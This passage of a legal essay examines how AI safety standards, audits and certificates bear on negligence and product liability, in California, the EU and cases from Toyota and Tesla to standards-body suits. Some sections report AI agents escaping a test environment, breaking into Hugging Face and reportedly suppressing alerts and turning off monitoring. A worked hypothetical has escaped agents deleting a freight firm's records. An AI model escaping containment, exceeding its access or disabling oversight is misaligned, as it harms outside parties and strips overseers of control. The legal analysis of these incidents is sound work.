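
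The clause also helps plaintiffs, because it covers the fact that an audit took place, whether or not the result was good. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must describe each deficiency they find and, where appropriate, a measure that would fix it. They must also list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and keep their supporting documents for at least ten years. For example, an auditor might report in 2029 that a developer never tested its model with distressed users, and the developer might ignore the report. If a distressed user is hurt in 2031, the report could show that the developer knew about the omission and that an expert thought it could be fixed.

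SB 813's final version covers less than the draft the Assembly committee considered in July. That draft included an "advanced safety standard", which would have assessed the risk a system posed in operation. Under the enacted laws, a "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A good result would therefore show more about the company's management than about the model's behavior.

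The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, and until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply, including any from ISO or NIST. They must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", though there may be none for much of AI safety testing.

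The software industry mostly opposed the bills, although OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California would have its own system of audits and standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet, another industry group, warned that companies could face incompatible ideas of best practice in different states. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as medicine and banking.

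The final law addresses much of this. It creates no commission, and it requires the agency to consider existing standards and align its own criteria with them as far as practicable. The objection about fragmentation is still partly valid, because another state could recognise different standards or auditors. But that risk comes partly from leaving tort law to the states, which already disagree about how much weight technical standards deserve.

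### Bills that have not become law

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, other legislatures have considered similar ideas, including a proposal for independent verification organisations in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5).

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would write voluntary technical standards and license independent verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year to check whether they complied with the law and whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The question of adequacy is much closer to the one a jury faces in a negligence case, so the assessment could become powerful evidence for either side.

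Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developer publishes specified information about the model. A developer could qualify without meeting any technical standard for safety testing. If Congress wants to protect careful developers, disclosure is a poor condition because careless developers can also meet it.

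### The presumption of conformity in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or sort emergency calls. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets requirements on matters including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure.

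Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail of the EU AI Act's requirements. The European Commission requests a standard from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees draft it and vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, regulators must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the Act's requirements, but only as far as the standard covers them, so following a standard on record-keeping would create no presumption about accuracy.

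Providers may prove compliance without following harmonised standards, but this can be more expensive. For instance, a company that makes certain biometric systems can assess its own product if it applies the standards in full. Otherwise it must hire an outside body to assess it.

The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline. A draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. The committees could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity under Article 40.

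The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for the main group of requirements to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, now start on 2 August 2028.

Article 40 also applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Until a harmonised standard exists for them, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but signing the code does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

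Even the full presumption covers only the Act's requirements, so it does not establish reasonable care. The Act also leaves intact people's rights to compensation under other EU laws. Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and the software conforms to every relevant harmonised standard. Three months later, the company's records show that the software often ranks stroke patients as non-urgent because it can't interpret slurred speech. The company decides to wait for the next scheduled update, and a caller dies. The software's conformity may be good evidence that the company tested it properly before release, but it does not show that waiting was reasonable.

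### The new Product Liability Directive

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI, so negligence is left largely to each country's own law.

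Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the relevant product safety requirements. Compliance with those requirements therefore counts in the manufacturer's favour, but it doesn't prove that the product isn't defective.

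Breaking a mandatory safety requirement has a stronger effect. If the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, Article 10 requires a court to presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Section 4 of the American Law Institute's restatement on products is similar but does not mention rebuttal.

The postponement of the AI Act makes this presumption less useful for now. If the emergency-call software injures someone in early 2027, the claimant can't rely on a breach of the Act's high-risk requirements, because they will not apply until December. The claimant could still use other safety laws or prove the defect directly. Once the claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was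 defective.

A manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. The defence protects a company that was legally required to use the dangerous design. It should rarely help a developer that followed a harmonised standard, because the developer was free to choose a safer method.

Another defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the old directive as depending on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. A developer therefore could not rely on a harmonised standard's failure to mention a danger if researchers had already published a clear description of it.

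## AI lawsuits so far, and a negligence case over safety testing worked through

The new AI statutes leave most injury claims to ordinary tort law, and few of those claims have reached a verdict. Two cases about car software reached one, and in both the jury heard about a technical standard. Most lawsuits over chatbots and AI agents have settled or barely begun.

### Coding rules and automation levels in two car cases

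In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and crashed, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), the plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had found more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C in Toyota's source code. MISRA C is a set of voluntary coding rules that a motor industry group wrote for the C programming language. Many violations are harmless, so the total proves little by itself. NASA engineers had earlier checked the software against a smaller set of the rules and found about 7,000 violations, but no electronic fault that explained the sudden acceleration.

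Barr's testimony was stronger when he connected a particular rule to the accident. MISRA C forbids functions from calling themselves, because each call uses more memory and the program can run out. Toyota's code broke that rule. Toyota had estimated that the program used 41 per cent of the memory set aside for function calls, but Barr put the true figure at 94 per cent or more. An overflow could corrupt neighbouring data and shut down the task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open. Toyota objected that nobody had shown this happening in Bookout's car, and Barr replied that the failure would leave no trace.

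The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, so no appeals court ruled on how much weight the coding rules deserved. An expert on AI testing would struggle to copy Barr's method, because violations of NIST's advice to test a system in conditions similar to real use can't be counted the way software counts violations of MISRA C.

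The second case began in April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Before the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude SAE J3016, the technical standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Tesla wanted to use it to show that its system was only Level 2, which means the driver must supervise the car at all times. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the judge found no undue prejudice and let Tesla rely on it.

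SAE J3016 was good evidence that watching the road was McGee's job. But it only classifies systems and doesn't specify how a manufacturer should keep drivers attentive, or whether drivers should be able to switch a system on where it works badly. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have done more to keep drivers attentive and to limit where they could use the system, and that its marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the car too much.

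In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The claims were for defective design and failure to warn, so the jury did not have to decide whether Tesla was negligent. A negligence defendant would have the same difficulty with SAE J3016, because correctly classifying a system is no evidence that its maker took enough care over it.

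Plaintiffs can use the same document to interpret advertising. In a federal class action, Tesla buyers argue that the company exaggerated what its cars could do. Hurwitz and Lu report that the parties disputed whether Tesla's statements implied one of the higher levels, and whether the company had applied for the permits that Level 3 features would need in California. The standard helps a court decide what a phrase like "full self-driving" would mean to an ordinary buyer.

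### Chatbots: a settlement and the state suits

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing that the company could have foreseen the danger to a child and had failed to design the app to prevent it. In May 2025 a federal judge let her main claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat everything the chatbot produced as protected speech.

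The parties in this case and several related ones settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided how a careful developer would have tested the app. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements like this one to slow the growth of case law, though companies may still change their practices to avoid being sued.

Hurwitz and Lu also list open questions that a trial would have raised about which technical standards apply when the danger comes from a user's attachment to a product, and what would count as an adequate warning when the product's appeal is emotional. A general risk framework would have helped the developer only a little. They describe a hypothetical company whose governance process never considered how its companion app should respond to a young user at risk of self-harm. Proof that the company followed that process would be just one fact for the jury to weigh.

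State governments have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida filed first, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a ten-count complaint of more than eighty pages, with claims including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Florida wants damages, a court order, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation.

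By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, partly through dangerous medical advice and conversations that encouraged paranoia, suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

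A state can prove deception by comparing a company's promises with its conduct, so it may not need a technical standard. To win its negligence count, however, Florida has to show what a reasonable developer would have done, and an expert could use NIST's generative AI profile or other developers' practices to explain that.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the incident on 29 September. LASST says that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI had switched off the software meant to stop high-risk cyber activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is asking for an order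 barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not seeking damages.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and argued that the practice was unlawful under the state's anti-hacking statute. It also cited AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026 that bars a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

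LASST's anti-hacking claim accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" gaining access to Hugging Face's systems or causing the access. However, a company that fails to watch its agents may be careless without knowing what they are doing. Negligence would fit that failure more naturally because it does not require knowledge, but the plaintiff would have to be someone who suffered a loss, such as Hugging Face, which is not a party to LASST's suit.

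Four campaign groups filed a broader complaint on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own descriptions of the danger and cites no technical standard. These descriptions include Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In a negligence case, such statements would be strong evidence that a developer could foresee serious damage. They would be weaker evidence that any particular test was too risky, because a company can expect AI to be dangerous in general and still have good reasons to think one experiment is safe.

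California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads unfair competition and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping. He says the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing.

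The opening paragraphs of Bonta's complaint don't cite NIST, ISO or any other standards body either. Bonta compares OpenAI's conduct with its public assurances about constant oversight and with its internal policies, which he accuses it of breaking. This is sensible because a jury or judge can easily understand a broken promise to monitor a test, whereas Bonta would need an expert to explain what NIST's framework required and why it applied to an experiment.

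OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This resembles the tug owner's defence in *The T.J. Hooper* and has the same weakness, since a whole industry can be careless. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI could also show that the other laboratories had looked for a practical way to contain such tests and found none.

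Technical standards may become more important if California wins, because the judge would have to write an order telling OpenAI what to change. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would face the same objection that defeated the Federal Trade Commission in *LabMD*. The judge could avoid it by naming specific measures, such as a maximum time for responding to an alert. A detailed technical standard on containing agents would make such an order much easier to write, but the main AI documents from NIST and ISO contain nothing so specific.

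### Whether courts already use NIST's AI framework

Some lawyers already tell companies that courts measure them against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. Fryc concludes that following one is becoming a baseline for reasonable conduct, even in states without an AI statute.

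Fryc is more cautious in the post's later legal discussion, writing that courts "can" use the framework and that it "can emerge" as important evidence. The post supports this with the South Carolina playground case, *Elledge*, and a 2012 federal cruise line decision, which held that advisory guidelines are admissible but not conclusive. Both decisions predate NIST's 2023 framework by more than ten years. Fryc also cites *Garcia*, but only as an example of plaintiffs treating a chatbot as a defective product. None of the decisions cited in the post uses the framework to define the standard of care.

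Hurwitz and Lu reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They name NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, and write that "few have been adopted by courts or incorporated into regulation". They discuss a court asking whether a developer followed NIST's framework as a future possibility. This is a general observation, not a count, and a survey of reported decisions would miss a trial judge who admitted the framework without writing an opinion. Still, their statement fits the evidence better than Fryc's summary.

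The two sources disagree mainly about how far the law has already gone. Most courts would probably admit NIST's framework as evidence, but a company that believed they had already adopted it as the standard of care would overestimate its legal protection. Fryc makes this mistake more likely by suggesting that following a recognised standard could decide most strict liability cases. Even courts that admit evidence of compliance in those cases usually still let a jury find the product defective.

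### A test that gets out of hand

A negligence claim over safety testing might begin with a California developer that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which confirms that it has a system for managing AI risks. On a Friday evening in March 2027, the developer starts a weekend test of 200 experimental agents in an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. Software monitors the agents and raises alerts, but no employee will read them until Monday.

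At 11 p.m. on Friday, some of the agents reach the internet, and the software raises an alert. At 1 a.m. they enter a freight company's booking system and begin to delete and alter its records. By 3 a.m. they have cost the company $300,000, and by Monday morning, when an engineer stops the test, another $2.7 million. The freight company sues for negligence, and the two sides collect the following documents.

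| Document | Contents | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, October 2026 | An auditor's finding that the developer's management system met the requirements | The developer had a process for managing risk |
| The developer's monitoring rule, 2026 | An engineer must be on duty throughout every agent test | Constant monitoring was practical |
| Internal memo, January 2027 | Agents escaped in two of the last hundred tests, but reached only the developer's own network | The developer knew that its environment leaked |
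| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | General advice on testing and monitoring | Specialists regard monitoring as part of managing AI risk |
| Public reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | An account of agents damaging an outside company | Developers could foresee this kind of accident |
| A rival's test procedure, February 2027 | An automatic cut-off ends the test if an agent contacts an unapproved address | Someone was already using this precaution |
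| A technical standard on agent tests, September 2027 | A requirement for a cut-off | The precaution was feasible, if the necessary software existed in March |
| CIS Controls | A list of basic security measures | Whether the freight company protected itself |

### Duty and the kind of loss

The judge first has to decide whether the developer owed the freight company a duty of care. The developer argues that the two companies had no relationship and that its certificate was not a promise to strangers. It is probably right about the certificate. Hurwitz and Lu explain that when plaintiffs try to turn a voluntary safety programme into a legal duty, courts usually want proof that someone relied on the programme or that it increased the risk. The freight company had never heard of the certificate, so it could not have relied on it.

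It has a better argument that does not depend on the certificate. The developer started the agents itself, and someone who starts something dangerous ordinarily owes a duty of care to the people it may foreseeably injure. After July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that damage to an outside company was unforeseeable.

The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because California courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for lost income alone. In 2019 the state's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers during a long gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. The freight company would argue that deleted records are damaged property, and the developer would answer that they are only information. If the developer wins, the claim could fail before a jury sees the documents.

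The freight company might also argue that testing such agents is so dangerous that the developer should be liable however careful it was. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts once treated flying this way, when few people understood its risks. If the judge accepted the company's argument, the certificate would not protect the developer from having to pay compensation. Most judges would probably prefer ordinary negligence, because the developer could have made the test much safer by monitoring it.

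### Breach and fit

The developer's lawyers first present the certificate, which is some evidence of care because an independent auditor examined how the company manages AI risk and was satisfied. They then call an expert to testify that few companies had undergone such an audit.

The freight company responds by asking for the auditor's working papers. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over process standards to depend on such records, and to pressure companies to preserve them. Suppose the papers show that the auditor read the monitoring rule and checked five tests, all on weekdays. The certificate would then prove that the rule existed and that staff sometimes followed it, but not whether they followed it on weekends.

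If the certificate's scope is limited to the developer's commercial assistant, the freight company can also argue that it is irrelevant to experimental agents. Bonta's complaint makes a similar distinction, alleging that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off during experiments. The developer can make a similar argument against NIST's framework, whose main provision on monitoring a system's behaviour concerns systems in production. The freight company's expert would have to explain why the reasons for monitoring a released product apply at least as strongly to an untested one.

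The monitoring rule hurts the developer more because the developer broke it on the night of the accident. But under *Wal-Mart v. Wright*, jurors cannot treat a company's own rule as the standard of care. The developer argues that the rule was stricter than reasonable care required, so the jury must decide whether weekend monitoring was worth its cost.

Suppose paying engineers to monitor a test over a weekend costs $9,000, and an escape into an outside company's systems would typically do $2.7 million more damage if nobody responded before Monday. Under the Hand formula, monitoring is worth paying for if the chance of such an escape is more than 1 in 300 per test, because $2.7 million ÷ 300 = $9,000. The freight company uses the memo to estimate the chance at 2 in 100, which makes the expected saving $54,000. The developer answers that neither earlier escape reached an outsider, and estimates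 the chance at 1 in 500, which makes the expected saving $5,400.

The jury could reasonably believe either side's estimate, so the freight company needs to point to a cheaper precaution, such as the automatic cut-off. Suppose the cut-off costs $30,000 to install and the developer runs forty tests in the first year, or $750 a test. It also stops one test in ten by mistake, wasting $12,000 of computing time each time, or an average of $1,200 a test. The total of $1,950 a test is well below $5,400. If the cut-off would have prevented as much damage as an engineer, leaving it out was negligent even on the developer's own estimate of the risk.

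### Timing, feasibility and causation

The freight company still has to show that the developer could have installed a cut-off by March 2027. The September standard could help, as the later standard did in *Sappington*, if the necessary software already existed in March. The rival's procedure is better evidence because the rival was using it before the accident. The developer will point out that the procedure had been public for only a month and that the rival ran smaller tests.

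Suppose the developer installed its own cut-off in April. The jury would probably hear about this only if the developer disputed that a cut-off was feasible. The developer could call a cut-off impractical and risk the jury learning that it had installed one, or it could admit that a cut-off was practical and argue only that it was not worth the cost. The argument about cost would be hard to win given the calculation above.

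Next, the freight company must prove that better precautions would have prevented its loss. It must prove this even though AB 316 stops the developer from arguing that the agents acted on their own.

Suppose the software raised sixty alerts that night, nearly all of them false, and engineers on earlier tests had needed about four hours to work through that many. An engineer on duty would then have stopped the test at about 3 a.m., too late to prevent the first $300,000 of damage but in time to prevent the other $2.7 million. A working cut-off would have ended the test at 11 p.m., two hours before the agents reached the freight company. Which precaution the jury accepts could therefore change the award as well as the verdict.

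The developer might argue that the agents would have disabled any cut-off. This argument has some basis, since according to Boone, Bonta's complaint refers to OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. But the freight company can reply that the alert sounded on Friday night, so the agents in this test had not disabled the monitoring by then. It can add that a developer with such doubts about its controls had even more reason not to leave the test unattended.

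The developer can also use a technical standard against the freight company. If the company had ignored a security update for its booking system for fourteen months, an expert could cite the CIS Controls to show that careful businesses install such updates promptly. California reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If the jury found the freight company 20 per cent at fault, the company would recover $2.4 million of its $3 million loss, or $2.16 million if the jury accepted only the argument about the engineer.

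If the judge accepts that deleted records are property, the freight company would probably win on these facts. It would rely mostly on the memo, the monitoring rule and the rival's procedure to prove its case. NIST's framework would add a little support for the freight company's expert. The certificate would barely help the developer on breach, because the auditor had not examined the practice that failed.

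The certificate could be more useful if the freight company asked for punitive damages, since it suggests that the developer took safety seriously. The memo would weaken that defence, because somebody at the developer had written in January that agents were escaping. Fryc cites *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a Tennessee case, as an example of a company that followed industry standards but neither fixed nor warned of a remaining danger it knew about. The jury would want to know who read the memo and why nobody was on duty two months later.

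## Who writes the standards, and who answers when they are inadequate

When a court admits an AI standard as evidence, the defendant's industry has usually helped write it. Many of the people who know how to test a powerful model work for AI companies, so a committee without them would probably write a worse standard, but they also know what each requirement would cost their employers.

### Who sits on the committees

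Most committee members are volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. Large companies can afford to send someone to meetings for years, while charities and small firms often can't. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. It found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and only 9 per cent from civil society.

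SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. The committee's public membership list names countries but not individual experts or their employers, so outsiders can't easily make the same count.

Companies may hold a large share of seats without controlling the result, because a firm that sells models and a bank that uses them may want opposite things. ANSI's rules are meant to make use of such differences. According to *Damned for Their Judgment* (Heidt 2010), no single interest group may hold a majority on a standards body, drafts must circulate widely for comment, and even one recorded objection goes automatically to an ANSI review board. Errors are more likely to be caught when people with opposing interests have to approve the same text, which is a good reason to trust a consensus standard over a single company's manual.

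The consensus rules for writing standards are weaker than the word "consensus" suggests. Heidt, who defends standards bodies, concedes that the organisation writing a standard chooses who votes on it. Outsiders may comment, but can vote only if that organisation appoints them. A party relying on an AI standard should therefore be ready to show who voted and whether anyone taking part represented the people the system might injure.

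Industry influence can make a standard too weak or too strict. The Federal Trade Commission investigated standards bodies from 1974 to 1985. According to Heidt, it worried that powerful members would set requirements too low, to save money, or too high, to shut out cheaper rivals. It considered several rules but adopted none.

If a committee full of AI developers recommends an expensive test, its members have accepted a cost to their own businesses, so a jury can reasonably hold that recommendation against a developer that ignored it. A small developer could still argue that its larger competitors had asked for more than safety required. Compliance with the committee's standard deserves less weight as evidence of reasonable care, because the same members had a motive to leave other tests out.

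### How two companies used a standards body against their rivals

The first of two Supreme Court cases on the subject concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. A new rival, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay and won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, in early 1971.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler code that forty-six states had adopted. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay complied. ASME passed the letter to Hardin,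 who wrote a reply warning that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

The answer was misleading, because a delayed cut-off placed high enough in the boiler would still work in time. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. ASME later investigated and cleared everyone, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

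The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law, even though the two men had not acted for its benefit. They had used its reputation, and ASME was in the best position to prevent that. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a motive to remain ignorant of what its volunteers did.

The abuse involved the interpretation of the boiler code, not its text. AI standards leave much more to interpretation, so an expert who relies on a guidance note about one should know who wrote it. A letter from two committee members deserves much less weight than a text the full committee approved.

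The second case was about the National Electrical Code, which allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires. A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the Code's publisher, NFPA, to allow its product too, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies packed the meeting with new members recruited solely to vote against it. A lawyer told the Court during argument that Allied, the largest of the companies, brought 155 people, including a sales director's wife. Together the companies had 230 votes, and the proposal lost by four.

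According to Judge Lumbard of the Second Circuit, a jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law allows. Allied argued that it had obeyed NFPA's rules and was entitled to the same protection as a company that lobbies a legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, saying that NFPA was not a legislature even though many governments routinely adopted the Code. Following NFPA's rules was also no excuse if those rules failed to protect the process from members with a financial interest in the outcome.

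An AI company that cites a standard's "consensus" status could face a similar reply. Suppose a panel of testing specialists recommends that outsiders attack every powerful model before release, and the wider membership deletes the clause. The published standard would no longer help a plaintiff, but the earlier draft and the panel's reasons might, as evidence that specialists considered outside testing practical. The company could answer that the wider membership had good reasons for deleting the clause, and the minutes might show whether it did.

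In both cases the winner was a business that had lost sales. Antitrust law offers little to someone physically injured because a standard was too weak. That person has to sue whoever made the product, or try to sue the standards body for negligence.

### The swimming-pool cases

The National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI), a trade association, published suggested dimensions for home swimming pools with diving boards. It didn't inspect pools or punish builders who ignored its advice. *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990) arose after a man broke his neck diving into his own pool. He had never dealt with NSPI, and the builder knew it only through its standards. The Alabama Supreme Court nevertheless let the claim against NSPI go ahead.

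The court relied on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which someone who undertakes a service necessary for a third person's safety may have to perform it with reasonable care, even if nobody is paying. Heidt illustrates the rule with a Louisiana case in which a cat bit a woman and a volunteer promised her husband to keep it confined until it was clear whether it had rabies. The volunteer carelessly let the cat escape, the woman had to undergo painful treatment, and the volunteer was liable. Heidt objects that the volunteer knew exactly who was at risk and for how long, whereas NSPI had published advice to the whole world.

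A Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against the National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI) in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000). The jury had set an injured diver's damages at $11 million, and NSPI's share was $6.6 million. NSPI sought bankruptcy protection, at least partly because of lawsuits over its standards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. By late 2002 it faced more than $50 million in claims.

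Other courts have refused to recognise a duty. A New York judge described an injured diver as "a faceless member of an unresolved class of persons" with no real relationship to NSPI. In 1999 a federal court in Louisiana refused to hold NFPA liable, partly because the prospect of overwhelming liability could discourage work on safety standards.

### The blood-bank case

In the early 1980s no direct test existed for HIV in donated blood. In January 1983 a federal task force on AIDS recommended "surrogate" tests, which look for other things that people at risk often have, such as signs of hepatitis B. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which set standards for nearly all the country's blood banks, opposed surrogate testing as unnecessary and too costly.

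William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984. The American Association of Blood Banks had never handled the blood, but a jury found it negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and held it responsible for 30 per cent of the $1.35 million loss, or $405,000. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

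The AABB had much more power than NSPI. It inspected and accredited blood banks, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own. The director of the blood centre that supplied Snyder's hospital called the AABB's standards "basically the Bible" and testified that the centre would have used a test if the AABB had recommended one. The testimony helped to prove causation, which is difficult when a standards body has only offered advice.

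The AABB argued, with some truth, that it was being punished for taking the wrong side in a scientific debate. In April 1984 the Food and Drug Administration had advised against relying on the hepatitis test alone, and most of an expert group rejected the test that July. Heidt adds that the test would have wrongly turned away about half a million donors, and that later evidence suggested surrogate testing would have prevented only 21 per cent of HIV infections from transfusions.

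The New Jersey Supreme Court replied that a duty of care requires only that a danger be foreseeable, not that it be proved. It also refused to give the AABB the protection that a government agency might have had. No statute had created the AABB, it answered to neither the public nor the government, and its members had a large stake in an industry with revenues of about $1 billion a year. Justice Garibaldi dissented because she thought the AABB was doing a regulator's work and should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith.

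A California court reached the opposite result on similar facts in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999). It applied the state's general test for a duty of care instead of section 324A, and foreseeability was the plaintiff's biggest obstacle, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000). The court added that the AABB would not have been careless even if it had owed a duty.

The organisations behind the main AI standards are harder to sue than the AABB was. NIST is a federal agency, and federal law generally bars negligence claims over policy judgments such as what to put in a framework. ISO doesn't inspect or certify AI developers. The auditors who issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are more exposed to liability, because courts usually impose a duty on those who approve a particular product. In 1969 a California court let a woman sue *Good Housekeeping* over its seal of approval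 on her shoes. An auditor would argue that it had approved a company's management system and not its model.

### Whether immunity would leave nobody answerable

Heidt wants courts to dismiss negligence claims against standards bodies, or at least to require proof of bad faith. His best argument is that most safety standards reduce one danger but increase another. A deeper pool makes diving safer but increases the risk of drowning. One jury could condemn NSPI for suggesting too little depth and the next for suggesting too much, because each would see only one kind of victim. The same could happen with AI. A standard that required chatbots to end a conversation whenever a user mentioned suicide might prevent some harmful replies but leave other users without help.

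Hindsight makes this worse. In experiments cited by Heidt, people who did not know the outcome gave an event a 33.8 per cent chance, while people who had been told it happened gave it 57.2 per cent. If jurors using the Hand formula inflated *P*, the probability of harm, in the same proportion, they would demand precautions costing up to 1.7 times the expected harm prevented. The experiments did not involve juries, so the 1.7 figure is only an illustration.

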